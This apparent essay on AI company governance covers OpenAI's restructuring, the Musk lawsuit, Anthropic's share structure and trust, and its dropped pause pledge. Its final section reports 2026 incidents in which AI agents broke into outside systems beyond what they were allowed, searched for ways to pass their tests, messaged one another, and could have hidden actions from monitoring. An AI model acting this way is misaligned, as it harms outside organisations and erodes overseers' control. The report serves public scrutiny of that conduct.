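
*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* blames "superstakeholders", its term for employees or suppliers whom the company cannot do without and who also hold a large stake in its future profits. Employees on ordinary salaries usually prefer a stable company to a risky one, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails. Shares give them a reason to want the gamble. OpenAI had protected its board against shareholders, but it then gave shares to people with far more leverage than ordinary shareholders.

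Employees had a lot of money at stake when Altman was dismissed, because they were expecting to sell some of their shares to investors. During the crisis, investors were pulling out of the sale, and some considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million at the new one.

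The chapter acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what happened and that the directors may simply have misjudged the staff and Microsoft. There is good evidence that they handled the dismissal badly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The review found that the directors had acted within their authority but had moved quickly and had not warned important partners, held a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal and then signed the employees' letter, testified in 2025 that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

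The directors also could have told the staff more. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. If she had said this on the first day, some employees might have waited to hear more before choosing a side.

Employees may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or fear that their project would collapse. More than nine in ten signed, leaving too few refusals to test whether employees with few shares were less likely to sign than those with many. Microsoft's job offer makes the signatures even harder to interpret, because it reduced what employees risked by threatening to leave.

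Poor preparation explains why hardly anyone defended the directors, but the superstakeholder account better explains why they could not wait for the anger to subside. A well-prepared board might have won over some of the staff, but it would still have needed Microsoft's servers on Monday morning. Weiss argues that under any such arrangement, even directors devoted to the public interest may back down if the company would otherwise fail.

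The Novo Nordisk Foundation did much better than OpenAI's board when it replaced most of its company's board in 2025. The foundation wanted faster growth, as other shareholders presumably did, and the tens of thousands of employees who make and sell the company's medicines could not all move to a competitor in a weekend. OpenAI's directors were trying to overrule the people who had the most money at stake and who also did the company's work.

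*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests paying staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. Someone would have to measure safety, though, and the number of shares that staff receive after three years cannot reflect a danger that appears after ten. The chapter also discusses bonds that a company has to repay only if it abandons its social mission. Selling these bonds would let the company pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares, and shareholders would lose money if their pressure for profit triggered repayment. Finding enough investors willing to buy such bonds would be difficult.

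### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would instead receive shares and spend its money on charitable work in areas such as health and education. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than its founders had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but it could halve that amount if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

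Musk complicated the plan by leading a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could sell to him, so its directors were free to reject the bid, and they did. But the bid made it harder to argue that the nonprofit's control was worth only a modest sum.

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Its signatories included three Nobel laureates, one of them Oliver Hart, co-author of the amoral-drift model. The letter argued that the existing structure gave OpenAI a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors, and that the plan would remove that duty.

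They also disputed whether OpenAI's need for capital was relevant. OpenAI's charter commits it to trying to build AGI but counts the mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve a good outcome. Brockman had once said that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world, whoever built it. On this reading, the charity's mission did not necessarily depend on OpenAI staying ahead, which was why the company needed the money.

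OpenAI could fairly reply that a laboratory with no advanced models would have little influence over how others build them. Altman also argued, in a May 2025 letter to staff and others, that OpenAI could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted and that meeting the demand might take hundreds of billions of dollars.

The need for capital is a convincing reason to have investors, but a less convincing reason to remove the nonprofit, because Microsoft had already invested or committed at least $13 billion while the nonprofit was in control. The board dropped the proposed removal from its plan in the same month as Altman's letter, a decision OpenAI attributed to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Investors later valued the company at many times its 2023 value, even though the nonprofit still had formal control. The profit caps, however, were removed.

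### What the October 2025 restructuring changed

The two attorneys general allowed a revised deal to go through on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

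The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its holding. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* explains that the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them, though others can dismiss them too. The Foundation can also halt the release of a model on safety grounds. It exercises its safety powers through a Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

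The attorneys general attached several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The chair of the safety committee may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who were not also directors of the company.
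- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than the balancing that ordinary PBC law requires, but the third is modest. When the deal closed, almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so mostly the same people ran the company and had the power to overrule it. Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish companies performed better financially when their foundations kept some distance. This suggests that the overlap is a weakness, although the study did not measure safety.

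Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) observed that a future nonprofit board could in theory dismiss OpenAI's leaders again, but that Altman's tighter hold over the board made this very unlikely. Outsiders also can't easily judge the nonprofit's power to stop a release. OpenAI paused some training and shelved a model in 2026, but a company can do that without an order from its owner.

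Critics also objected to the price the nonprofit accepted for its claim on future returns. Under the old structure, it was entitled to everything above the caps, and it exchanged that claim for a fixed share of the company. The table illustrates such an exchange with invented numbers, assuming the caps limit investors and employees to a total of $100 billion.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
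|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | $20 billion | $31 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $520 billion |

In this example, the nonprofit gains from the exchange if total profits are below about $135 billion and loses if they are higher. The caps were meant for the case in which AGI produced enormous profits, and the nonprofit loses most from the exchange in that case. The Foundation would recover part of that loss through a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI never fully disclosed the actual caps, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the deal was fair.

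In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, as saying that OpenAI may have transferred more of the public's wealth to private interests than any other charity. An OpenAI employee replied that the company now had the same structure as Anthropic and the clothing firm Patagonia. That reply addresses criticism of public benefit corporations in general, but not the complaint about how much the nonprofit gave up. A stronger defence is that the Foundation became one of the richest charities in the world, with shares it could eventually sell, while its earlier claim might never have paid anything.

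The attorneys general were more effective here than scholars who doubted their resources would have expected. As with the .org registry, they had a proposed transaction to review and well-organised opponents who told them what to look for. They will have less help checking, year after year, whether directors ignore profit when discussing safety.

### Musk v. Altman

In August 2024 Musk, who by then owned a competing AI company, sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in California. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust by turning a charity he had funded into a business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. His lawyers sought between $79 billion and $134 billion.

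Much of the argument before the trial was about whether a donor can enforce a charity's purpose. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's cash had reached it through donor-advised funds and another nonprofit, Y Combinator's research arm. A donor-advised fund is a charity that takes legal ownership of a gift, gives the donor an immediate tax deduction, and then passes the money on, usually as the donor suggests. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up his rights over the money in exchange for the deduction, and that gifts for a charity's general purposes do not create a trust that the donor can enforce. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had ruled early on that Musk had sufficient standing for the case to continue.

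The trial ended on a different point. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so his claim was timely only if it arose in August 2021 or later. But Altman had sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit arm in March 2019, and OpenAI had made Microsoft's first investment public that July. Musk's side argued that the breach came later, pointing to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

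Nobody therefore decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) confirms that they never ruled on the allegations. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the claim against OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

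The closing arguments did touch on how much the Foundation really controls. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said the Foundation was only nominally in charge and had hired its first employees a month before the trial. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had donated without conditions and had favoured a for-profit as long as he controlled it. Musk's motives do not show whether OpenAI kept its promises, but they probably made him a less persuasive defender of them.

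Musk said the next day that he would appeal, and some headlines implied he had already filed. He had only asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on these claims, which would let him appeal while the rest of the case continued. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account based on the court record, found that by August 2026 she had not entered that judgment and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Competition-law claims and OpenAI's counterclaims remained, and the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and DW reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date on which Musk should have sued is a question of fact.

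### A possible share listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft papers for selling shares to the public. It had not set a date and said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. It later delayed the listing, and Brockman said he thought it would be ready in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026).

A stock market listing would give OpenAI another large source of capital without automatically ending the Foundation's right to appoint directors. It would also make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the PBC's directors balance competing interests. Shareholders now need a 2% holding to sue, worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's 2026 valuation, but after a listing $2 million of shares would be enough. A pension fund or a wealthy campaigner could then bring a case that only a handful of investors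 can bring now. So could a shareholder who thinks OpenAI spends too much on safety, although the condition that directors ignore financial interests in safety decisions should make that case hard to win.

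## Anthropic: a for-profit with a trust and founder control

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a for-profit company, and it reached the stock market before OpenAI did. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must weigh other interests alongside shareholders' returns. It has no nonprofit parent. Control rests mainly on two special shares that carry no right to profits. Anthropic described both in the S-1 it made public on 26 October 2026. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

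### Five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of share, while most listed companies have one or two. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describe the five classes, drawing on the company's IPO filing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
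|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
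| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues | No |

Founders of technology companies often keep control through shares with ten votes each, and they lose some of that control whenever they sell or give shares away. The voting weight of the Class F share instead adjusts to stay at 50.1%, however many other shares exist. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg points out that they could give away 98% and keep the same say over the controlling vote.

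The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. At the time of the filing, it had four. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other three were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

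Anthropic's trustees choose most of the company's directors and give advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. The directors oversee the managers who decide how to train and release Claude, the company's AI model. The directors chosen by the trust could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, though the trust cannot do so itself.

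Anthropic's trust gains nothing from a higher share price, unlike the foundations behind OpenAI and Novo Nordisk, which hold valuable stakes in the companies they control. The trust therefore has less reason than those foundations to favour growth over caution.

### Seats on the board

The trust may fill a majority of the board's authorised seats, but a vacancy can leave its appointees without a majority of the sitting directors. If the trust fills four of seven seats and one of those four is empty, the board has three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Something like this seems to have happened in May 2026, when a director's departure left a board of six, only three of whom the trust had chosen, by one count. The trust can restore its majority by filling the seat, so it would be partly responsible if the gap lasted.

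All shareholders entitled to vote on general matters elect the remaining directors, so in practice the founders choose them. The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee. She is the chief executive's sister and one of the seven founders. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

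### Who wins a disagreement

Suppose the public shareholders want Anthropic to release a profitable model and the founders want to hold it back. The shareholders would lose any vote, because the founders have 50.1% of the votes. The S-1 warns that holders of Class A shares generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". The founders also own Class A shares that give each of them about another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so all seven voting together have roughly 61%.

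Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes that any four can therefore direct it. Those four could outvote the other three founders and every public shareholder combined, although Libnanews' *Anthropic* says that some decisions require a larger majority of the founders.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share's votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while the Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favour. The Class F votes then also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. Public shareholders can therefore decide an issue when the founders are deadlocked, though the founders' own shares make up a little over a fifth of the Class A votes.

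A dispute between the founders and the trust is harder to predict. If the trust's directors are a majority of the sitting board, they can delay a model over the founders' objections and replace a chief executive who refuses to comply. The founders cannot remove those directors in an ordinary vote, because only the trust elects and removes them. Each side can veto a merger, because Delaware law normally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve it.

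The founders may also be able to overrule the trust together with the employees, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Other accounts describe the employees' Class E shares as voting only on limited matters, which Popular AI calls "specified protections". Libnanews reports that the rules on the trust's share have their own conditions for amendment. These accounts are consistent with Mowshowitz's if employees can vote on changes to the trust's powers, which is the most plausible reading but still an inference. On Mowshowitz's account, the founders need the employees' support, so they could not abolish the trust with their 50.1% alone.

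If he is right, Anthropic has given its employees something like a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in November 2023. Anthropic's employees are superstakeholders too, and the listing made thousands of them millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. If the trust wanted to halt the company's main product, it would be asking those employees to accept a fall in their wealth.

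Some way to overrule the trust is still defensible, because trustees can be foolish or captured. The Spanish savings banks showed what can happen when nobody can correct the people in charge. Before the listing, critics complained that Anthropic had not disclosed under what conditions its investors could override the trust. A power shared between founders and staff is at least harder to use than one that investors could exercise alone.

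### When the founders leave

The founders would eventually lose their extra votes if fewer than three of the seven remained in their joint company for 90 days in a row. That would start a 450-day transition, after which Anthropic would cancel the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors the trust does not choose.

Even then, an investor who bought every Class A share could not take over the board, because the trust would still choose most directors. Directors would also serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, so shareholders could replace only some of their own directors each year. The design is therefore a strong defence against the hostile bidder in Hart and Zingales's model.

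The trust should matter more in practice over time. While the founders run the company and agree with one another, the trustees would find it very hard to act against them. Once the founders have gone, the trust will be the most powerful body left.

### Anthropic's case for the design

Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter while he worked there, so he knew the earlier attempt well. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, he told them it could not.

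Part of that answer is well founded. Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's nonprofit directors, have to give some weight to investors' interests, which may reassure the investors the company needs. Most of the power at Anthropic also lies with founders who have stayed together for more than five years. But the structure avoids a crisis like OpenAI's partly by making the founders hard to remove, even when removing them would be justified.

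The S-1 calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, founder control is meant to serve the common good and insulate the company's leaders from market forces. Because the controlling share pays nothing, a founder can give away valuable stock without giving control to whoever ends up holding it. Anthropic also committed 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, to a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $82 billion at the first day's closing price.

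The filing also covers the possibility that the trust's share passes to a holder with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but this protection is limited because the duty leaves them wide discretion.

### Objections to the trust

A trust is useful only if somebody can make its trustees do their job. Before the listing, the trust agreement reportedly gave that power to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, but not to members of the public harmed by an AI system. The company and the stockholders have reasons to complain if the trustees are too strict, but little reason to complain if they are too lenient. A charity's beneficiaries also lack this power, so they depend on an attorney general to enforce the trustees' duties.

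Shareholders can also sue the directors. The listing made this much easier by lowering the holding they need to $2 million in shares, or about 20,600 at the first day's closing price. The MPower ruling suggests that shareholders would struggle to win against informed and disinterested directors, however those directors had balanced the competing interests.

Outsiders have also tried ordinary litigation that does not depend on the trust or on the duties of a PBC's directors. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, claiming that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

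Weiss doubts that outside stewards can restrain an AI company even if they want to, because they may lack the leverage to enforce a decision or the expertise to make it. Anthropic's trustees have considerable legal leverage because they can replace most of the board. But they cannot replace the researchers, and new directors would still have to rely on managers to explain what a model can do. Threatening to appoint different directors is also a slow way to respond to a model due for release within a week.

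The four trustees are distinguished in public health, security, economics and physics, but none made a career of building advanced AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Anthropic would presumably reply that it intends the trust to cover several fields, including AI safety, and that trustees who choose directors need judgement more than technical skill. This is reasonable as long as the directors they choose have the technical skill. The two members of the safety and risk committee come from the drug industry and government. Narasimhan, from the drug industry, at least knows a field in which companies must show that a product is safe before they sell it.

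The mission is also hard to measure. If Anthropic delays a model by three months, its accountants can estimate the lost sales, but nobody can observe whether the delay prevented an accident. A trustee who suspects that the company has become careless has no indicator like a falling share price to cite. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Kevin Frazier (2026) talked with Roberto Tallarita about the filing as an experiment in corporate governance. Tallarita, like Lucian Bebchuk, puts more faith in regulation. Their argument is stronger for a mission like Anthropic's than for a promise to leave old redwoods standing, which anyone can check by visiting the forest. Regulation could at least require particular tests and publication of the results.

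### The pledge to pause

Anthropic also tried to bind itself with a written policy that predates most of its share structure. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own precautions. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its ability to build them outpaced its safeguards.

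People compared the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic of Anthropic says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in this way.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on publishing Risk Reports and plans for safety work called Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

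Anthropic's reason was that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the most advanced models will come from the less careful ones. Hart and Zingales's clean firm faces the same problem when a dirtier rival takes its customers. A conditional promise may also be more honest than an absolute one that the company would break under pressure.

Critics saw the change as proof that voluntary promises do not last, and the newsletter Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. The timing supports them. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when anyone could have made the same argument, but by 2026 keeping the promise would have required a far greater sacrifice. This resembles what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift, except that no bidder or hostile shareholder was involved. The founders were in charge throughout, and the trust did not prevent the change.

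The change took away a clear standard that outsiders could use to judge Anthropic. Whether the company has a "significant lead" is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic makes that judgment itself. The change does not prove that Anthropic has stopped caring about safety, because a company can drop a rule and still be careful.

### What the S-1 told investors

The S-1's risk section is about 94 pages long. It warns that Anthropic's models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and that a catastrophic incident could cause damage too large to insure. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company says its structure has no direct precedent among public companies. Investors were also told that the trust's and founders' interests may differ from their own.

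Several of Anthropic's warnings to investors concern what its mission could cost them. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, and its decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests even in the long term. An ordinary company's board would usually say that caution increases long-run value, but Anthropic told investors in advance that it might not.

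Anthropic also listed the opposite danger, one that companies rarely name as a business risk. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of the filing, reports a warning that competition, senior staff departures or rapid growth could pull the company away from its mission, which would damage the culture it credits for its success.

These warnings are weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave. Lawyers include every plausible danger in such documents because a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue over it. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If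 Anthropic does believe this, it has a strong reason to hurry work that it considers dangerous.

Anthropic's contracts add to the pressure. Accounts of the filing put its commitments to buy computing power at between $600 billion and $800 billion, depending partly on what they count. Some of these contracts cannot be cancelled, and Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage", so much of the bill would stay the same if it paused for safety and its sales fell. These debt-like obligations make Anthropic more like Pacific Lumber than its unusual shares would suggest, because a lender or supplier who must be paid can limit a company's choices without holding any votes.

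Amazon and Google have several kinds of influence over Anthropic. They hold non-voting shares, and marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. All three companies also sell competing AI models.

### The listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the range of $70 to $78 it had given earlier that month, and trading began the next day. Headlines about a $2 trillion company were based on the opening price of $111.50. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion including stock options and similar rights, or $1.27 trillion counting only existing shares, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

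The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, and a private sale of shares raised another $26 billion. A nonprofit could not have sold shares in either way. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company obliged to consider the public benefit. If they did, others more than made up for it, since investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Nobody can tell what investors would have paid for an ordinary company with the same products.

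Weak voting rights did not deter buyers either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that American technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand control, so these figures do not show that founder control improves results.

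That day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (full statement in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Taken literally, this restores much of what the company removed from its policy in February, without the exception for competitors. The promise is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, in which Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

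Amodei also argued that the money strengthened the company's resolve, and it does give Anthropic more room to pause. The sales, added to the $112.4 billion it held at the end of June, left it with more than $200 billion before later spending. That is enough to survive a long delay that might have ruined it in 2023. But its computing commitments are about three or four times that amount, so it still needs its revenue to keep growing.

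The first days of trading are little evidence of whether shareholders will tolerate caution that costs them money. The research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the shares' weakest year in its forecast, as employees and early investors become free to sell in stages around the first earnings reports.

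## How AI companies of different form acted in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps and little human help. The agents were taking security tests, and neither company had meant them to attack anyone outside. A foundation controls OpenAI, while a trust and seven founders control Anthropic, so their responses allow a rough comparison between the two forms. Google, Meta and xAI have more conventional owners, and there is less public information about how they acted.

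### Agents outside their test environments

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, and had tried to keep them off the internet. From 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. The agents were mainly looking for ways to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

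OpenAI had missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with others and that agents were reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related breakdown in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, staff connected the attack to their own agents the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

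OpenAI monitored many of its training runs for this sort of behaviour, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems because a testing partner had left internet access on by mistake. The Anadolu Agency reported that some of the incidents dated back to April. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 was allowed to use the internet but took unauthorised actions there. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

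The table sets these incidents beside other occasions in 2026 when a company held back a model or its training.

| Event | When the company knew | When the public knew | What it paused or withheld | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Signs in late May; cause on 20 July | 21 July | Some training for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Research delays and extra computing |
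| Anthropic models enter outside systems | July, after a search | 30 July and 4 August | Outside security tests; higher-risk training for several weeks | No figure published |
| OpenAI agent in training reaches a public chatbot, 20 September | After 15 minutes | 25 September | Most work with its most capable models for 11 days | No figure published |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra falls short in safety tests | Not stated | 28 September | Its October release | A new product |
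| Anthropic fears theft of its models | Not stated | 26 October | Early training of a new model for more than a month | Possible loss of revenue |
| Anthropic holds back its next model | Not stated | 30 November | The release | Shares rose |
| Meta has safety and security concerns about a Muse model | Not stated | 15 September | The launch, for a time | No figure published |

OpenAI and Anthropic both published within days of working out what had happened. But Hugging Face had gone public before OpenAI did, and Anthropic might not have looked without OpenAI's example. There is no sign that either company's special governing body discovered the problem.

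### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Most of these facts come from the companies themselves. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to review the Hugging Face attack, and they published a 91-page review. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and OpenAI's response after the attack.

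Outside testers can also reach a less reassuring conclusion than the developer. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best does what people want. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one simulated test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results may be right, because the tests differed.

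By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that neither group had verified this.

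Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) describes four models that reached outside systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. It presents this as a new disclosure, though Anthropic had already reported much of it in July. Anthropic's IPO filing did add detail, including that one model gained administrator access to an outside system and saw someone's personal data.

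### Who decided to pause

According to the OpenAI Foundation, its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. The committee, which had four members when Fortune (2025) described it, can also halt a release.

Nothing OpenAI has published shows the committee using that power in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the August pause, says only that "we" had slowed down. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly defended the pause, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Under OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, an internal group advises, management decides, and the committee oversees the process.

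Management therefore probably made these decisions, though the public record does not show whether the committee was consulted. The committee's power may still have mattered, because managers who expect a veto may hold a model back themselves, just as the threat of a takeover can change a company's conduct before a bidder appears. But managers worried about lawsuits, customers or their own consciences would have done the same. Clearer evidence would be a case in which the committee blocked a model that management wanted to release, but no such case is public.

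The Foundation strengthened the committee in September by appointing Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a nonprofit in the same field. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the Foundation, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. He arrived too late to influence the August pause, and OpenAI has not said whether he had a say in the later decisions.

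Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) has the same gap, as it does not mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It credits the security team with starting a company-wide effort in April and describes the later pauses as decisions that "we" took. This omission is roughly what one would expect, because the trust does not run the company day to day.

Neither company's most distinctive safeguard has a documented role in its restraint. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposed that investors test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after a company misses a revenue target. The events of 2026 were a much easier test, because both companies could raise enormous sums while they paused.

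### What the pauses covered

Most of the 2026 pauses stopped only part of a company's work. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning only for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* also described the pause as limited. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and stopped some research that let models run code or use the internet.

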